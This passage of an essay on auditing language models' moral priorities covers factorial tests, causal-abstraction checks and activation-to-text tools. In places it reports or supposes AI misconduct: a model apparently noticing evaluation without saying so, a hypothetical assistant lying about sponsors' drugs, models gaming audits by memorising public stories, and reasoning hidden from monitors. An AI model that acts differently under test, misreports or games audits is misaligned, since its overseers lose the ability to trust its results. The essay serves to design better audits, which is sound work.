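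When fitted to all four rows, the weighted sum predicts that the model will pick Maya 61.5% of the time in every row. If the auditor counts correct guesses, the sum and the table score the same. Guessing "Maya" every time is right in 61.5% of cases, and the table can't beat that because no guess can be right more than 50% of the time in the first and last rows. Only when the auditor compares probabilities does the table do better, because the sum is off by 11.5 points in every row and the table is right in all of them.

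With more attributes, the table has too many rows to fill, and the auditor needs something like a neural network. If the network predicts no better than the sum, the model's choices may be additive, or the network may have had too little data. To find out which, the auditor can simulate the same number of answers with a known interaction and check whether the network detects it.

The held-out stories should have new wording as well as new answers, because a vector that predicts only familiar wording would be of little use. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well. The auditor could also hold out whole combinations of attributes, as in the 88% prediction above, since a sum should predict combinations that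 weren't used to fit it.

An average score isn't enough to judge a weight vector, because it can hide large errors. The additive model of people's Moral Machine choices was almost as accurate as the network overall, but it was off by 40 points on one dilemma. The auditor should report the largest error as well as the average, and should repeat part of the test with Maya compared to someone else, in case the audited model's rule depends on the comparison.

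### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A vector can pass this test even if the model isn't responding to anything moral. For example, stories about dishonest teams might use gloomier language, and the model might be reacting to that language. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they think competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

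They call for both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. For example, an auditor could rewrite the stories in cheerful language, which should not affect the model's choice, and then make the team honest without changing the tone, which should change it. These tests give better evidence of competence than a list of correct answers. But they examine only the model's inputs and outputs, so they don't directly test mechanistic faithfulness, which concerns the processing in between.

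### Swapping values inside the model

Causal abstraction is a standard for such claims. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a neural network if changing a quantity in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) give formal versions of this definition in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

In the earlier example of the nurse and the painkiller, suppose an auditor claims that severe pain adds 2 to the model's log-odds of giving the drug and a rule against the drug subtracts 1. To test this with an interchange intervention, the auditor runs the model on a story with mild pain and no such rule, then on another with severe pain. The auditor then copies the part of the activation that should represent the pain from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the model will answer the first story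 as if the pain were severe.

| What the auditor pastes in | Predicted log-odds | Predicted probability of giving the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |
| Severe pain | 2 | 88% |
| A rule against the drug | −1 | 27% |
| Both | 1 | 73% |

Only the last row tests whether the model adds the weights of the two considerations. If the probability stays at 88% when both the rule and severe pain are present, the rule has no effect when the pain is severe, and no fixed weight on the rule can describe that.

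The usual score for such experiments is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. This is too lenient for testing weights, so the auditor has to compare the probabilities of the answers. A model that gives the drug 73% of the time has the same most likely answer as one that gives it 88% of the time.

Even then, the auditor can only infer the weight from how far the probability moves. Swapping can replace only what differs between two stories, and the weight should be the same in both.

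### Can the auditor make any account fit?

The difficulty is finding which part of the activation represents the pain. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation so that a few of the new coordinates act like the variable in the algorithm. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes, the researcher freezes the network and adjusts the rotation until swapping those coordinates gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The method therefore searches for an interpretation of the network under which the researcher's account is true.

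Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, rather than just a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions a suitable mapping exists between any algorithm and any network that performs the same task. The assumptions include that every layer keeps all the information in the input and can still produce every output. "This model adds up care and authority" and "this model puts care first, then authority" would then both count as true of the same network, provided that both predict its answers.

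The proof alone might not worry an auditor much, because the mapping it describes relies on perfect information about the network and the inputs, and it may be impossible to learn such a mapping from limited data. But the researchers also trained flexible mappings and tested them on new examples. In one task, two people find something, one of them gives it away, and the model has to name the other. On this task, the mappings reached almost perfect accuracy even on untrained language models with random parameters. They also worked on small trained models that couldn't do the task.

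Rotations were a better test in this experiment because they came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. But a test limited to linear mappings can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear mappings join features that have no causal connection in the model. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A moral audit could go wrong similarly if the coordinates for "care" actually represented the patient's age.

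A weight vector also requires the model to represent care and authority separately. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every intervention, this doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter standard, constructive causal abstraction, requires a separate block of the network for each variable. Loyalty and authority might well fail this standard, because their directions nearly coincide in many models.

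An auditor can check whether a fit is meaningful by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the model, and again with a false account that exchanges the weights on pain and the rule. If either search produces about as good a fit as the original, the original fit is not evidence for the account. Training the mapping only on single swaps and testing it on double swaps in new stories would also help. These checks require access to the model's activations, which outside auditors of commercial models often don't have.

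### Rare exceptions

The exceptions that matter most to an auditor may be very rare. Suppose a medical assistant tells patients the truth about side effects 98% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the drug's maker sponsors the hospital. If one question in a thousand concerns such a drug, its overall rate of truthful answers is 97.9%. No one would notice the difference, and the model would still get a high weight on honesty.

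If one question in 1,000 is about a sponsor's drug, a random sample of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing none. An auditor would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a single false answer could easily be mistaken for noise.

A factorial design solves this problem for any condition on the auditor's list. If half the test questions concern a sponsor's drug, the average falls to 54%, and the results for the two halves look completely different. The design requires many comparisons, however. Twelve attributes with two levels each make 4,096 combinations, and if each combination has a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, the auditor will get about 200 false alarms. Retesting the suspicious combinations with new stories would eliminate most of these false alarms.

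The design can't help with a condition that nobody thought of, or with one that every test shares, such as being a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought it was being evaluated without saying so. These signs were more common in test conversations than in real use, and rewriting the tests to be more realistic made them rarer. If a model gives honesty more weight when it suspects a test, the weights in the auditor's vector will apply only to tests. The auditor can try to vary the suspicion by including conversations that closely resemble real ones, and see whether the weights change.

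### Training towards the vector

Once a regulator or customer compares vectors, developers have a reason to train their models towards a good one. Some researchers already treat value scores as targets. After measuring ten Schwartz values in 106 models, Zhang and colleagues proposed an "Alignment Prescription", which picks the least demanding change that should bring each value's score to the desired level. It uses prompts for values that shift easily and further training for those that don't. They report that the method moved the scores without harming the models' general abilities.

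The trouble is that very different models can have the same score. Suppose the target is that an order should make a model 10 points more likely to do something, averaged over just and unjust orders in equal numbers:

| Model | Effect of a just order | Effect of an unjust order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| B | +30 | −10 | +10 |
| C | −10 | +30 | +10 |

A developer who trains towards the average has no reason to prefer B to C. The training will tend to produce whichever pattern is easiest to learn, and the score will look the same either way. A company that had to show that loyalty doesn't affect its commendations could even submit the model that judged Maya, because that model's loyalty weight is exactly zero.

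A model may also learn to pass the test without learning the value it is meant to measure. Kearns describes how models memorise questions from ability tests that appear in their training data, and how companies distort rankings by publishing only some of their results. Both problems could also affect a moral test with public stories.

An auditor can keep most of the stories secret and replace them regularly. If training changes the vector on the public stories but hardly changes it on the secret ones, the model has learned the public stories. The auditor should also not announce which interactions the next audit will check. Publishing a full table of results instead of an average makes the audit harder to game, because the table would show differences between models B and C that the average hides.

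### What could be reported instead?

A more detailed report must be useful enough to justify its extra length. This table compares the main options for a model with six two-level attributes. Testing all 64 combinations in ten stories and both orders takes 1,280 prompts, which is enough to roughly estimate a single vector.

| Report | Length | Cost beyond the single vector | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
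| Distribution of vectors | 27 numbers (6 averages, 6 spreads, 15 correlations) | High, because every situation needs its own vector | Unstable priorities |
| Weights by context | 24 numbers for four contexts | Four times as many prompts | Priorities that differ between known contexts |
| Pairwise terms | 21 numbers | No new prompts, though small interactions need more answers | Reversals, such as loyalty to a dishonest team |
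| Thresholds and constraints | Six weights and a few sentences | About ten levels to test per threshold, far more for a constraint | Points where the model gives way, and refusals to trade |
| Library of test cases | Hundreds of cases or more | Writing and replacing the cases | Exceptions that no formula includes |
| Written description | One page to a short book | Careful reading, and checking against choices | Reasons and exceptions that are easier to put in words |

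Pairwise terms are the most worth adding, because a factorial test already contains the data for them. An auditor could publish them as percentages, like those in the table about Maya, so that readers don't have to interpret a weight that depends on where the scale starts. Adding terms for larger combinations soon becomes impractical, since the Moral Machine data would need more than 11,000 terms to cover every combination of three features.

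Zhang and colleagues prefer a distribution to a single average, and sent about 150,000 queries to each model to estimate that distribution. A distribution shows how much the vector varies but not which situations change it. A model that puts care first in questions about home and authority first in questions about work could have the same distribution as one that switches between them at random, but only the first model would be predictable.

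Whether variation is a fault depends on how the model is used. Wasson and colleagues cite Haas and colleagues' view that a model with many kinds of users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. For such a model, a stable mixture of rankings could be good. In high-stakes work governed by a protocol, a single, consistently applied ranking may be better.

Reporting weights for each context makes it possible to match a model to its job. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that an AI system used in law may need to be less sensitive to context than a personal assistant. They also propose two measures that would be easy to report. The flip rate is the share of dilemmas in which the context reverses the model's decision, and the boundary mass is the share in which its probability of choosing either option is close to 50%. Both add information to an average, because an average shift of 10 points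 could mean that the probabilities moved slightly in every dilemma or that one decision in ten reversed completely.

This report's weakness is that someone has to choose the contexts. When Sauter and Schirmer broke their results down by moral rule, context had a significant effect in 21 of 24 combinations of rule and context. An auditor who allowed for all of these effects would have a separate vector for almost every kind of dilemma.

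### Lines that a model won't cross

A threshold takes few questions to find if the model's answer switches only once as the stakes rise. To learn how many lives would justify breaking a rule, the auditor can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten steps narrow a range of 1 to 1,000 to a single number, although the auditor needs several answers at each step if the model is noisy. The report can then state the result in a plain sentence, such as "the model breaks confidentiality to prevent a death but not to prevent an injury".

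Absolute constraints require much more testing. An auditor who tries 3,000 times to make a model violate one, and fails every time, can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about one in a thousand. This bound applies only to attempts like those in the test, and a determined user will try other kinds.

Developers already describe values in this mixed form. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) describes the 84-page constitution on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. The constitution contains a few bright lines, such as never creating bioweapons, and otherwise relies on judgment to weigh competing considerations. A document that long can include many more exceptions than a formula can.

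An auditor has to report what the model does, and a constitution only describes what the developer wants. To compare a written description with a vector fairly, the auditor can ask several people to use the description to predict the model's choices in held-out cases, then check whether their predictions are more accurate than those from the vector's weighted sum. If the readers disagree about what the description implies, it is too vague to be much use as a summary.

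A library of test cases avoids this vagueness because it records what the model did in each case. It is too long to read through, but an auditor can search it and rerun it after an update to see which answers changed. Its value depends on which cases it includes. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues criticise research on moral competence for relying too much on prepackaged moral scenarios. The author of such a scenario has already picked out the facts that matter, whereas a model working in a hospital may have to notice for itself, in a long conversation, that the patient never agreed to the treatment.

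### Turning activations into text

An auditor could also read the reasoning that models often write out before they answer, but this record may be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to developing tools that can help with safety soon. It also makes the team more eager to monitor models by inspecting their activations directly. One way to make activations readable is to translate them into text.

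Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One copy of a language model describes an activation in a few paragraphs, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Nobody knows for certain what an activation represents, so the researchers judge a description by how accurately the activation can be rebuilt from it, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains.

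The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. That is a lot for a few paragraphs of description, but the remainder could include whatever determines whether the model favours care or authority. The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description may mention a king who isn't in the text. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the descriptions for neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

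The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything that affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

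Such descriptions might show an auditor that a model is thinking about a hospital rule, but they don't measure how many hours of pain the rule is worth. They are more useful for finding attributes the auditor has missed. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data. Similarly, if lawsuits kept appearing in the descriptions of the model's thinking about the nurse's dilemma, the auditor could add lawsuit risk to the list of attributes, write stories with and without it, and rerun the factorial test.
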